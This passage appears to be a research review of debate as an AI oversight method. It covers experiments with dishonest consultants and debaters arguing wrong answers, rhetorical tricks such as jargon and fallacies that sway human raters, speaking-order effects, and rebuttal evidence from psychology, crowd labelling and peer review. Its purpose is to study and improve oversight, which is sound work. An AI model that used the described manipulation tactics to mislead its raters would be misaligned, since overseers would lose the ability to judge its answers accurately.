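Verified quotations may not be essential either. Khan and colleagues used software that marked quotations matching the story, and they expect debate to fail without a check like this, because a debater could invent a story to fit the wrong answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had no quotation tool, yet the judges still became more accurate. However, their final accuracy of 58.6 percent was far below the 84 and 88 percent in the experiments with verified quotations. The subjects and judges also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the quotations.

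In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges saw less evidence in debates than in consultancies, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain the advantage of debate. Human consultants quoted 402 new characters per round, while the two human debaters together quoted 362. Over a whole session, judges saw 5.8 percent of the story in a consultancy and 3.5 percent in a debate. Who chose the evidence mattered more. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

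That opponent could quote it in an opening statement, before anyone has replied. Much of the benefit of debate might therefore come from hearing the other side's case, with later rounds adding little. Experiments with a single round of argument give some reason to doubt this, since neither Parrish and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues found that two opposed arguments made people more accurate. But both teams compared the arguments with evidence alone, a harder baseline to beat than a consultant who lies half of the time.

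Michael and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 as the debater is a further hint that the quality of replies matters. Judges were right in 78 percent of these debates and 80 percent of the consultancies, so debate had no advantage. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges rated how well GPT-4 responded to its opponent at 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. In addition, 35 percent of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared earlier in the debate.

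If debate works because of replies, poor replies should remove the benefit, as happened here. But GPT-4 was also worse at finding evidence and much worse at lying. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60 percent when a human consultant did. Debate can't offer judges much protection from lies they already see through. Debate did have an advantage with the stronger models in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but those models were better at several of these things at once.

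Even among human debaters, one side didn't respond to the other's arguments in 5 of the 24 debates with a wrong verdict. In 9 of the 24, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. These categories overlap, but they suggest that a rebuttal round can fail because the defender doesn't address the critique or because the rater misses the answer.

Practice may also have widened the gap that Michael and colleagues found. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June. By the time they held regular feedback sessions, their participants were experienced at human debates but still learning how to question a consultant. The other three experiments don't have this problem, and their gaps were similar in size, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

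Researchers could separate the effect of later rounds from that of opening statements by reusing transcripts from simultaneous debates. One group of judges would see only the opening statements, another would see two rounds, and another all three. The debaters expected three rounds when they wrote, so their reasons to be honest would be the same in every version. Comparing the two-round and three-round groups would come closest to measuring the effect of rebuttals, because each side can first answer an attack in round three. Debaters also use that round to raise new objections, so researchers would have to remove those objections or ask the debaters to write a final turn that only replies.

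## Who benefits from speaking first or last

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that human raters were right more often when the side with the correct answer spoke first. This is the opposite of what we would expect if raters side with whoever speaks last, although the study's design can't show that speaking order was the cause. An earlier experiment found an advantage for the second speaker, but its judge was a language model, and it also has a confound.

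### Detective debates with human raters

Liu and colleagues had language models write debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct choice.

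The debates had six turns. Each side described the events, then argued for its accusation, then rebutted the other side's. The same side went first at every stage, so the side that spoke second also gave the final rebuttal.

| | Correct when the true side spoke first | Correct when the true side spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| All debates | 63% of 179 people | 41% of 190 people |
| Unmanipulated debates only | 75% of 32 people | 32% of 40 people |

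In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to include a rhetorical trick. People chose the first speaker 61 percent of the time across all debates, and 71 percent of the time in the debates that had not been rewritten (bottom row).

However, each story had only one speaking order. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues consider this balanced and say it lets them estimate the effect of order without confounding. It does put that side in each position equally often, but if one pair of stories was easier than the other, the difference in difficulty would look exactly like an effect of order.

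The next table shows how much the stories differed. The rater figures cover the 242 people whose written explanations the team analysed. The readers are visitors to the website 5-Minute Mystery, who voted on whether each suspect was guilty. Their column shows the culprit's share of all the guilty votes that the two suspects in the debate received. The last column shows how six model judges did on the unmanipulated debates.

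| Story | True side spoke | Raters correct | Readers' votes for the culprit | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |

Raters did 22 points better on the trophy story than on the briefcase story, although the true side spoke second in both. That gap is as large as the difference attributed to order. Two of the four stories opened with the true side, and there are only six ways to choose that pair. Even if order had no effect, the two stories with the highest accuracy would be that pair one time in six. The published p-value of less than 0.001 was calculated as if the 369 people were independent evidence about order, but they judged only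 four stories.

The stories also differed in their clues. In the necklace story, the thief's high heels would have left marks in the bedroom carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Across all four stories, 53 of the 56 people who relied mainly on physical evidence had read one of the two stories in which the true side spoke first. Better clues could therefore explain some of the apparent advantage of speaking first.

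The website votes suggest that the clues don't fully explain the difference. Readers of the full stories gave the culprit an average of 68 percent of the votes in the first pair and 72 percent in the second, so the second pair was no harder for them. But the debate raters were 29 and 35 percentage points below those readers on the two stories in which the true side spoke second, compared with 12 points below and 13 points above on the other two. This comparison is rough because the website's readers saw every clue and had more suspects to consider.

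The model judges read the same text as the raters but more often chose the second speaker, in 15 of 24 verdicts on unmanipulated debates and 231 of 384 on manipulated ones, about 60 percent in total. If the first speakers had better material, the models didn't respond to it. People may therefore have favoured the first speaker because of the speaking order, but four stories can't establish that. A large last-speaker effect among these raters is harder to believe, because the second pair of debates would have had to be weak enough to hide it.

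The format also limits how far the result applies to rebuttal rounds. Raters who hadn't read the story learned about it from the first speaker, who could choose which facts to mention. Michael and colleagues had made their opening statements simultaneous to prevent this kind of framing. By contrast, someone rating a model's answer has usually seen the question and the answer before any argument starts.

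The final speaker in these debates also had little chance to exploit its position. The models wrote each rebuttal in reply to a fixed summary of the opponent's case, without seeing the opponent's wording, and the last rebuttal didn't answer the one before it. The final speaker could benefit from being fresh in the rater's mind, but not from having read everything the other side wrote, whereas a defender in ABA has both advantages.

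### Manipulated arguments and unchanged rebuttals

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in whether rhetorical tricks would sway raters. They tested four:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to an early point as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language.
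- **Verbosity:** the debater writes at greater length and adds another supporting reason.

The team applied each trick to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the other side in others. People chose the first speaker 66.9 percent of the time when that speaker used the trick, and 49.7 percent when the opponent did. The average shift towards the side using the trick was half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The problem with speaking order doesn't affect this result, because each side used the trick in some of the debates about every story.

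The shift remained after the opponent's rebuttal, but the researchers had manipulated only one side's turns and kept the other side's from the original debate. The opponent therefore couldn't point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. The experiment shows that a rebuttal written for a plain argument doesn't cancel the effect of a manipulative version, but it leaves open whether an opponent who had read the manipulative version could have done so.

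The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary piece of rhetoric, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of the six model judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. A developer might still face similar selection, since training can favour whichever style wins. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but it also gave raters an additional reason that could legitimately have persuaded them. The estimates for the other tricks ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points, and none of the four was statistically significant on its own.

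The tricks may have mainly helped the side that spoke last. In debates without tricks, 71 percent of people chose the first speaker. That share did not rise when the first speaker used a trick, but it fell by 21 points when the second speaker did. Only 72 people judged the debates without tricks, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a contrast this lopsided about one time in 25. If the pattern holds, manipulative language would be more dangerous in a rebuttal that ends the exchange than in an argument that the other side gets to answer.

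Few people who read a manipulated debate could tell how it had been manipulated. After giving their verdicts, 55 percent of them reported noticing some bias, but so did 49 percent of people who read an unmanipulated debate. Only 30 percent of those who read a manipulated debate identified the manipulated side, and 11 percent identified the type of trick. People who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Spotting a trick may protect people from it, but some may simply have called the side they had already rejected biased.

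Identifying the manipulated side did not make people more accurate either. Of those who identified it, 52 percent were right about the culprit, compared with 51 percent of the rest. Half of the tricks supported the true accusation, so a rater who distrusted them would reject good arguments as well as bad ones. A rater who discounts a critique because of its jargon could make the same mistake.

People also chose the manipulated side more often when it spoke first (67 percent) than when it spoke second (50 percent). This difference follows from the overall preference for the first speaker, though Liu and colleagues present it as a further effect of order. In the manipulated debates, people chose the first speaker 58.3 percent of the time on average, 8.3 points above an even split. A side therefore gains about 8.3 points by speaking first and loses about as much by speaking second, which accounts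 for the 17-point difference.

### A model judge that favoured the second speaker

The clearest reported advantage for speaking last comes from an experiment with a model judge. In the 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues had four language models debate 145 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates.

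In the sequential version, each side had three turns of about 200 words. Each pair of models held 290 debates, and each model opened half of them. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates, and would rarely win more than 161 by chance. The second speaker won more than 161 in five of the six pairings.

The second speaker had two advantages besides speaking most recently. It could attack its opponent in all three of its turns, while the first speaker had nothing to attack in its opening turn. The first speaker also couldn't answer the second speaker's last turn. A defender in ABA likewise gets an unanswered last turn, but it can attack the critique only once.

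Another possible explanation is how the debaters got their positions. The first debater chose which position to defend after reading a description of the judge, and the second had to defend the other. Carro and colleagues had written these descriptions to conflict with the opinions the models had expressed on their own. For example, when a model had put duty above revenge, the description was of a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The debaters often changed position to suit the description, much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge.

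But the real judge never received the description and was instructed to be objective. If it shared the opinions that the other models had expressed, the first debater would often have chosen the less popular position to please the described judge. The second debater would then win because it had the better position, not because it spoke second.

A small imbalance would be enough. On average, the judge chose the same position in 85.9 percent of the sequential debates on a given question, so the position itself seems to have mattered far more than who argued for it. Suppose the first debater picked the judge's less favoured position 60 percent of the time. The second debater would then win

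0.6 × 0.859 + 0.4 × 0.141 ≈ 57 percent

of debates, or about 166 of 290, with no effect of speaking order at all.

Letting the other model open doesn't remove this problem, because if both models choose the position that suits the described judge, that position opens the debate both times. The simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues held on the same questions would provide a better check, since every model argued for both positions and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. If the positions that opened the sequential debates lost just as often in the simultaneous ones, the choice of position would explain the result. If they did better in the simultaneous debates, order or the additional attack must have contributed.

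Even a real preference for the second speaker wouldn't show that the judge made more mistakes, because these questions have no correct answers. We also couldn't infer much about people from it, since people and models seemed to lean in opposite directions on the detective debates.

### When people favour the first or last message

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether it is better to speak first or last. In 1925, Frederick Lund had college students read documents on opposite sides of a controversial issue and found that the first document had more influence, which is called a primacy effect. In 1950, Cromwell found the opposite, a recency effect. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale examined the question in a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy, others found recency, and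 some found neither. Later researchers therefore looked for the conditions that produce each effect.

Timing can affect whether speaking first or last is an advantage. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested this with an edited court transcript in an experiment published in 1959. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* explains that the case concerned damages for a defective vaporizer, and that the researchers grouped each side's material together. People who received both sides in one session and gave their opinions a week later leaned towards the side they had received first. People who received the two sides a week apart and gave their opinions straight after the second leaned towards the second.

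Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and forgetting the older message did not account for the change in opinion. Being fresh in the rater's mind may therefore be too simple an explanation for why a rebuttal wins.

A rater who reads an answer, a critique and a rebuttal in one sitting and decides immediately experiences neither of these delays, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a strong order effect. The risk would be greater if a developer collected critiques one week and sent the rebuttals to the same raters the next. Showing the critique again beside the rebuttal should reduce that risk.

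The effect of order also depends on how much thought people give the messages. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) ran two experiments that varied the order of opposing messages and how relevant the topic was to the reader. The first message had more influence on final judgements when conditions encouraged careful thought, while the last had more influence when people gave the messages little thought. They argue that people who have worked through an argument hold the resulting attitude more strongly, so it is harder to change.

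On this account, a last-speaker effect is most likely among hurried or bored raters. Careful raters may hold on to an early opinion even after a sound reply. In rebuttal rounds, it isn't obvious which message counts as the first. A rater who has already checked and approved the answer may resist the critique, while one who starts to think seriously only on reading the critique may form a firm opinion then and resist the rebuttal. Asking for a considered verdict before showing the critique might therefore help the answer's author as well as provide data. The belief-adjustment model instead predicts that verdicts at each step will favour the latest message.

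The conditions in Liu and colleagues' experiment seem to favour the first speaker. Raters had to open every turn in sequence and wait before moving on, could earn a small reward for accuracy, and gave a single verdict at the end. They were also judging a person's guilt. LibreTexts reports that first impressions are especially powerful when we judge people, but also that there is some evidence of a strong recency effect for presentations. Raters of computer code might therefore favour the first speaker less than these raters did.

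### Remedies, and why a rebuttal can't change places with its critique

The simplest remedy is balanced assignment, where half of the raters for every item see each order. Liu and colleagues could have done this with the same number of participants by showing the true side first to half of the people assigned to each debate and second to the other half.

Balancing the speaking order makes the average fair but doesn't remove the effect of order from individual verdicts. Suppose raters would choose the right side 70 percent of the time without any order effect, and speaking first raises a side's chance of being chosen by 20 points. Raters are right 90 percent of the time when the true side speaks first and 50 percent when it speaks second. The average is still 70 percent, so a comparison between two models remains fair, but the label for any one answer depends partly on which order its rater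 saw.

A developer could instead collect two independent verdicts on each item, one in each order, and keep only the items on which the verdicts agree. In the same example, both raters are right 45 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5) and both are wrong 5 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.5), so 90 percent of the remaining labels are correct. This method requires twice as many verdicts and discards half the items, probably including many of the difficult ones that the developer most wanted help with.

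Simultaneous turns remove the second speaker's opportunity to see and attack the latest argument. Reading order can still have an effect, since a rater has to read one side first. Carro and colleagues (2025) therefore combined simultaneous turns with swapping. For each question, they used six pairs of debaters, two assignments of positions and two orders of presentation, which gave 24 verdicts.

Swapping the order of the arguments works there because neither argument in a round depends on the other. A rater can't follow a true rebuttal without first reading the critique it answers. For the same reason, Carro and colleagues didn't swap the arguments in their sequential debates.

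Having the two sides write new text in the opposite order isn't a true swap either. In the Python example, a critic who had seen the defence would probably drop the complaint about empty lists and look for another fault. A change in the verdict could then come from the new objection or the new order. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) make this point about groups of models that work out an answer together, where the first speaker has more influence over the others.

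Researchers can reorder the turns in a debate as long as each reply still comes after what it answers. In an ABA exchange, the only possible order is answer, critique, rebuttal. Researchers therefore cannot use reordering to tell whether the defender gained by responding well or by speaking last. To separate the two, the evaluation needs another turn from the critic or a defence written without seeing the critique.

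A debate between two answers allows more speaking orders. If each side makes an argument and then rebuts the other's argument, without answering the other's rebuttal, either side can argue first and either can give the final rebuttal. The same text can therefore be presented in four orders, and comparing them would separate the effect of opening the debate from the effect of closing it. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the side that opened never closed, so the two effects were inseparable. Their debates would suit such an experiment, because the models wrote every rebuttal in reply to a fixed summary.

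If a side wins 55 percent of the time when it closes and 45 percent when it doesn't, detecting the difference takes about 390 independent verdicts in each condition, according to the formula for comparing two proportions. The same 780 verdicts could also measure the effect of opening, as long as the experimenters used many different debates and showed each one in all four orders. The results would indicate how much the final position can affect verdicts when the wording stays the same. A rebuttal would need to have a larger effect than that to show that its content mattered.

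## Replies to attacks in psychology, crowd labelling and peer review

Psychologists, crowdsourcing researchers and conference organisers have all studied people who see an attack on a claim and then a reply. In the psychology experiments, a good reply restored some of the confidence lost after an attack, but usually not all of it. These experiments rarely paired a sound attack with a misleading reply, so they provide almost no evidence on whether such a reply restores confidence in a claim that was rightly attacked.

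### Restoring belief in a claim

In formal argumentation, a claim regains its full standing once someone defeats the only attack on it. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people reason this way. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and showed each of them six sets of three short arguments. One set was about a car:

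- **Claim:** Alex's car battery is dead, so the car will stop.
- **Attack:** Alex got a new battery today, so the battery works.
- **Reply:** the garage was shut today, so Alex didn't get a new battery.

Participants rated the claim's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) at each stage.

| What participants had read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Claim | 5.9 |
| Claim and attack | 4.0 |
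| Claim, attack and reply | 5.2 |

The reply recovered 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost after the attack, or 63 percent. The remaining shortfall of 0.7 points was statistically significant (p = 0.007). With stable differences between people set aside, the attack accounted for 59 percent of the variation between the first two stages, and the reply accounted for 34 percent of the variation between the last two.

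Rahwan and colleagues suggest that an objection, even a refuted one, makes people think of other objections. But the replies may also have been too weak to justify a full recovery. When 18 other people rated the attacks' conclusions, the average fell only from 5.1 to 4.1 after they read the replies. A rating of 4 meant "as false as true", so the replies left people undecided about the attacks. Their indecision seems reasonable, since Alex could have bought a battery elsewhere.

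The belief-adjustment model also reproduces these ratings. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ratings are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.70, which match the model's formula for an attack of strength 0.39 and a reply of strength 0.40. Because both strengths can be chosen to fit the data, the model could match almost any fall and partial rise, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. But it shows that people could produce the same pattern by giving equal weight to two opposing messages, without noticing that one refutes the other.

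In a second study, with 47 people, some participants read two replies that contradicted each other. For example, the attack relied on Cody being a bird, and the replies were that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Confidence recovered about as much as after a single reply, which is logical because Cody isn't a bird either way. A rater should be more careful with a defender who claims both that the Python function returns `None` for an empty list and that it returns zero. Either claim would mean that the function doesn't crash, but the contradiction suggests that the defender hasn't checked.

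In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the original experiment with more people. Among the 103 who finished, the average rating was 5.61 for the claim alone and 5.21 after the attack and reply. Another 96 people saw all three arguments at once and gave a single rating, which averaged 5.12. The difference between 5.21 and 5.12 has a margin of error of about 0.26, so asking for several verdicts probably didn't change the last one much. That is encouraging for experiments that ask raters for three verdicts, although the arguments here were very short.

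A third group first read general rules that hinted at possible objections, such as one saying that a car's battery works if someone changed it that day. If people lose confidence because an attack reminds them of other objections, these rules should have lowered their initial ratings and reduced the later shortfall. Instead, ratings were higher both before the attack and after the reply, and the shortfall remained. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues therefore doubt that explanation. They suggest that some participants may have seen the attack and the reply as contradicting each other, with neither clearly winning. Order may also have played a part, because participants always saw the claim first.

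The researchers wrote every reply in these experiments to defeat the attack and support the original claim. No participant saw a sound attack followed by a bad reply, so someone who moved towards the latest message would have produced the same fall and rise as someone who understood the arguments. The experiments still suggest that raters may mark down a good answer slightly even after a successful rebuttal. Participants could not check whether the garage was shut, so the shortfall might be smaller when raters can check the reply, for instance by running the code.

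### Replies to science denial

Longer and more realistic messages produced a similar partial recovery. In six online experiments with 1,773 people, two psychologists tested how a science advocate should answer someone who denies scientific findings. Five were about vaccination and one was about climate change. Before and after the exchange, participants reported their attitudes and their intention to get vaccinated or act against climate change.

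All participants heard or read the denier's case. In one example, the denier argues that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't 100 percent safe. Some participants then received no reply. Others received one that gave facts about the vaccine's safety, exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, or did both. In the vaccine example, exposing the technique meant pointing out that no medical product, including aspirin, can be completely safe.

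The comparison between no reply and a reply resembles the one between AB and ABA. The table gives the benefit in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Benefit for attitudes | Benefit for intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, compared with none | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Replies with facts, compared with everyone else | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Replies that exposed the technique, compared with everyone else | 0.31 | 0.31 |
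| Both kinds together, compared with one kind | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

If the changes follow a bell curve, a benefit of 0.57 means that a random person who saw a reply has about a 66 percent chance of a better result than a random person who saw none. With a benefit of 0.31, the chance is about 59 percent. The second and third rows show smaller benefits partly because "everyone else" includes people who saw the other kind of reply.

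In five of the six experiments, an advocate's reply usually didn't fully undo the damage the denier did to attitudes and intentions. In exploratory analyses, replies seemed to help most among people with little confidence in vaccines and among American conservatives, the groups the denier had also influenced most. Similarly, the raters most affected by an unsound critique might benefit most from a rebuttal, but they might also be the most affected by a misleading one.

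The two kinds of reply had similar effects, and combining them added little or nothing. Perhaps one good answer is enough, or people may be responding simply to an opponent who speaks last and sounds reasonable. The experiments can't separate these explanations because no group saw an irrelevant reply of the same length.

They also never tested a misleading reply to a sound criticism, since the denier always argued against the scientific evidence. Exposing a rhetorical technique could be risky in a rebuttal round, because a defender can accuse any critic of using one. For example, a user might ask for code that handles an empty list, and a critic might correctly say that the function crashes on one. The defender could then sound sensible by complaining that no code can handle every conceivable input.

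### Attitudes that outlast a correction

A person may accept that an accusation is false and still think less of its target. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information continued to affect people's attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately.

Raters might respond to a refuted critique in the same way. If they score answers rather than accept or reject them, a good answer might get a 5 instead of a 6 because of an objection the rater no longer believes. Experimenters could detect this by asking raters separately whether the critique was correct and how good the answer is. Even a small penalty could matter in training if critics repeatedly make the same false objection.

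In three other experiments, people who learned that something positive they had read about a politician was untrue ended up with a less favourable opinion of the politician, even though a journalist had made the mistake. The researchers think that people correct too little for false criticism and too much for false praise. If raters do the same, a refuted critique would still lower an answer's rating, and so would a mistaken claim in its favour that the defender later withdrew.

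Corrections can also wear off. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, report that people update their beliefs very well right after a correction but rarely sustain the change. Raters who decide immediately after the rebuttal largely avoid this problem, but the refuted critique might still affect how they later judge other answers from the same model.

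Corrected accusations resemble only the restoration case, because the accusation was false and the correction was true. The equivalent of relapse would be a true accusation followed by a false denial. Opinions of politicians also differ from judgments of code or mathematics, where a rater can often test the answer and has less reason to care who is right.

### Crowd workers who could change their labels

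Crowdsourcing researchers had workers argue about labels partly because voting fails when most workers are wrong, but a worker with the right label may be able to explain it to the others.

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues built a system that asked some workers to justify their labels, then showed those justifications to workers who disagreed and asked them to reconsider. In an experiment on a difficult language task, this improved individual workers' accuracy by 20 percent. Accuracy improved further when the researchers counted only workers who gave complex explanations.

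In MicroTalk, workers read a counter-argument to their own label but couldn't discuss it with the person who wrote it. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) added that discussion by pairing workers in live conversations of several turns, where they could respond to each other's reasoning. One task was relation extraction, in which workers decide whether a sentence states a certain relationship, such as where a person was born. *Cicero* reports that earlier argument systems raised workers' average accuracy on this task by 6.8 percentage points, and that the new system raised it by 16.7.

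The extra 9.9 points suggest that replies can add a lot to a single counter-argument. However, unlike the earlier systems, Cicero also let workers talk in real time and address the actual reason for a partner's mistake instead of offering a general justification. Those features may have contributed as much to the improvement as the extra turns did.

A rise in average accuracy also doesn't show how many workers changed in each direction. Let a be the share of labels that are right before the discussion, c the share of wrong labels that workers correct, and d the share of right labels that workers abandon. Then

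change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ad.

If 60 percent of labels were right at first, a gain of 16.7 points could mean that workers corrected 42 percent of the wrong labels and kept all the right ones. They could also have corrected 72 percent of the wrong labels and abandoned 20 percent of the right ones, in which case they would be much easier to mislead.

The figures are clearer for another task, based on the word-association game Codenames, where accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. If both figures refer to the same workers, only 1.2 percent of labels were wrong after the discussion, so workers must have abandoned fewer than 2 percent of the right labels and corrected at least 96 percent of the wrong ones.

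This is close to the ideal result for a rebuttal round, perhaps because of the task. Someone who can't solve a word puzzle can often recognise the solution once it is explained, just as a rater who missed a line of code can see what it does once a defender points to it. Many disputes about model outputs have no explanation that settles them so clearly.

Crowd workers also defend labels they believe in and can change their minds when they hear a better argument. A defender in ABA may have to support the answer even after finding the critique convincing. Results from crowd work therefore probably overstate how well rebuttal rounds would work, especially when the answer is wrong.

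These systems also depend on each item having a right label. Schaekermann (2018) points out that earlier work on crowd argument focused on correctness and assumed that workers could resolve every disagreement. If two raters disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, both may have good reasons. A rater who changes sides after a discussion hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake, and the developer may lose useful information about how opinions differ.

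Live discussion also takes much more of people's time. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) proposes using a language model as the discussion partner, so that annotators don't need to work at the same time. This could make replies practical for large rating projects, but the model's arguments may also lead annotators to change correct answers to wrong ones.

### What reviewers do after an author response

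Many computer science conferences already use a form of rebuttal round. Reviewers criticise and score a paper, the authors respond, and the reviewers may change their scores. Unlike the rater in ABA, the reviewers write the critiques themselves, so they may find it harder to admit that an objection was wrong.

In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), Gao, Eger and colleagues analysed reviews from ACL 2018, a large conference on language processing. They had scores from before and after the authors' response for 3,870 reviews. The last column covers papers with at least one review of the kind in that row.

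| Score after the response | Reviews | Average before | Average after | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 245 | 2.65 | 3.76 | 49.8% of 227 |
| Lowered | 248 | 4.17 | 3.04 | 7.2% of 221 |
| Unchanged | 3,377 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 22.8% of 1,119 |
| All reviews | 3,870 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 24.7% of 1,538 |

Reviewers changed about 13 percent of the scores, raising and lowering them about equally often, and the average stayed the same. If replying last gave authors a large advantage, the average should have risen. But authors didn't strictly reply last, because reviewers could also read one another's reviews and discuss the paper at this stage.

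The other reviews seem to have mattered more than the authors' responses. Gao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. They measured its performance with an F1 score averaged over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

| Information used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None (always predict no change) | 0.301 |
| Text of the author response | 0.336 |
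| All reviewers' scores | 0.526 |
| Both | 0.540 |

The best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the others. Reviewers tended to move towards their colleagues, which the researchers called peer pressure. The response had a small but statistically significant effect, and it mattered more for borderline papers. For those papers, convincing, specific replies to the reviewer's points were associated with higher scores.

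In a later clarification, *Additional Notes*, Gao, Eger and colleagues explain that their term "peer pressure" covers both the pull of other reviewers' scores and the influence of the ideas in their reviews. A reviewer may therefore have a good reason to lower a score, such as a serious mistake that a colleague found. To separate the two influences, the researchers suggest showing some reviewers only the scores and others only the comments.

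The team also rated replies to about 300 criticisms. Strong replies averaged 90 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 53 for weak ones. The strong replies often disagreed with the reviewer and cited line numbers or figures. Weak replies were usually polite and conceded the point, but made only vague promises to fix it. This suggests that a strict length limit could hurt a defender with good evidence. However, the researchers rated how good the replies seemed, not whether the criticisms were justified.

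Figures from other conferences vary, partly because the conferences count different things. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) collected several of these figures in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*.

| Conference | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 (machine learning) | Reviews with a changed score | 9.8% of 12,154 |
| CHI 2020 (human–computer interaction) | Papers with any change in average score after a rebuttal | 59% of 2,273 |
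| CHI 2020 | Papers whose average score changed by at least 0.5 | 8% of 2,273 |
| ICML 2020 (machine learning) | Reviewers who updated their review | 43% |

A paper's average changes if any of its reviewers changes a score, so the 59 percent for CHI isn't comparable with the 9.8 percent for NeurIPS. At ACL 2018, score changes affected 26.9 percent of papers but probably changed the acceptance decision for only 6.6 percent. Even so, 96 percent of authors surveyed at a 2015 programming languages conference agreed that they should have the chance to respond, and only 41 percent thought their reviewers had enough expertise. Fairness to authors can justify a response period even if it rarely changes a decision, but for a developer collecting ratings, replies are useful only if they make the ratings more accurate.

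### Why changed scores are hard to interpret

These records can't show whether the changes made the scores more accurate, because nobody knows the correct score for each paper. The 245 raised scores at ACL could include scores for good papers that had been criticized unfairly and for weak papers with persuasive authors. An unchanged score could mean that the reviewer ignored a good reply or rightly rejected a bad one.

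Papers with a raised score were more likely to be accepted, but the committee used those scores to decide, so acceptance isn't independent evidence of quality. The link between specific replies and higher scores also doesn't show that specificity persuaded the reviewers, since it may be easier to give specific answers about a good paper.

The ACL data also don't include a comparable group of reviewers who reconsidered their scores without seeing a response. Some reviewers would have changed their scores anyway, particularly after reading other reviews. The average starting score was 2.65 for reviews that went up and 4.17 for those that went down, as we would expect if reviewers with extreme scores moved towards their colleagues' scores.

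A conference could learn more about the effect of the response by choosing at random which reviewers see it before updating their scores. The organisers could then compare those scores with the updated scores of reviewers who had not yet seen it. They would still need papers with known strengths and errors to tell whether the changes were warranted. Gao and colleagues suggest hiding reviews from other reviewers until the end, which would make the effect of the response easier to see. A developer can do the same by keeping raters from seeing one another's verdicts.

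### A randomised test of whether reviewers cling to their scores

Reviewers might change their scores too little because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this with 108 researchers who had recently published in computer science or a related field. Each reviewed the same invented paper, which contained an animated graph of its main results.

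The control group saw the animation. The other group saw a single frame from it, in which the paper's method improved a score by only 0.02, from a baseline of 2.21. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenters told them that a technical error had frozen the graph. They then saw the full animation, in which the improvement was 0.4, and could change their scores. If they weren't anchored, their revised scores should have matched the control group's.

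The researchers compared the groups by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Score | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the method | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Overall | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The revised scores were almost the same as the control group's, so the experiment showed no sign of anchoring. This suggests that reviewers can fully correct a first impression when they see clear evidence that it was wrong.

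The experiment was too small to rule out anchoring. With two groups of about 54 people, each probability has a margin of error of roughly 0.11, so the true value for the overall score could be as high after the correction as it was before. The result for the evaluation score is stronger, but more than half of the original gap could remain.

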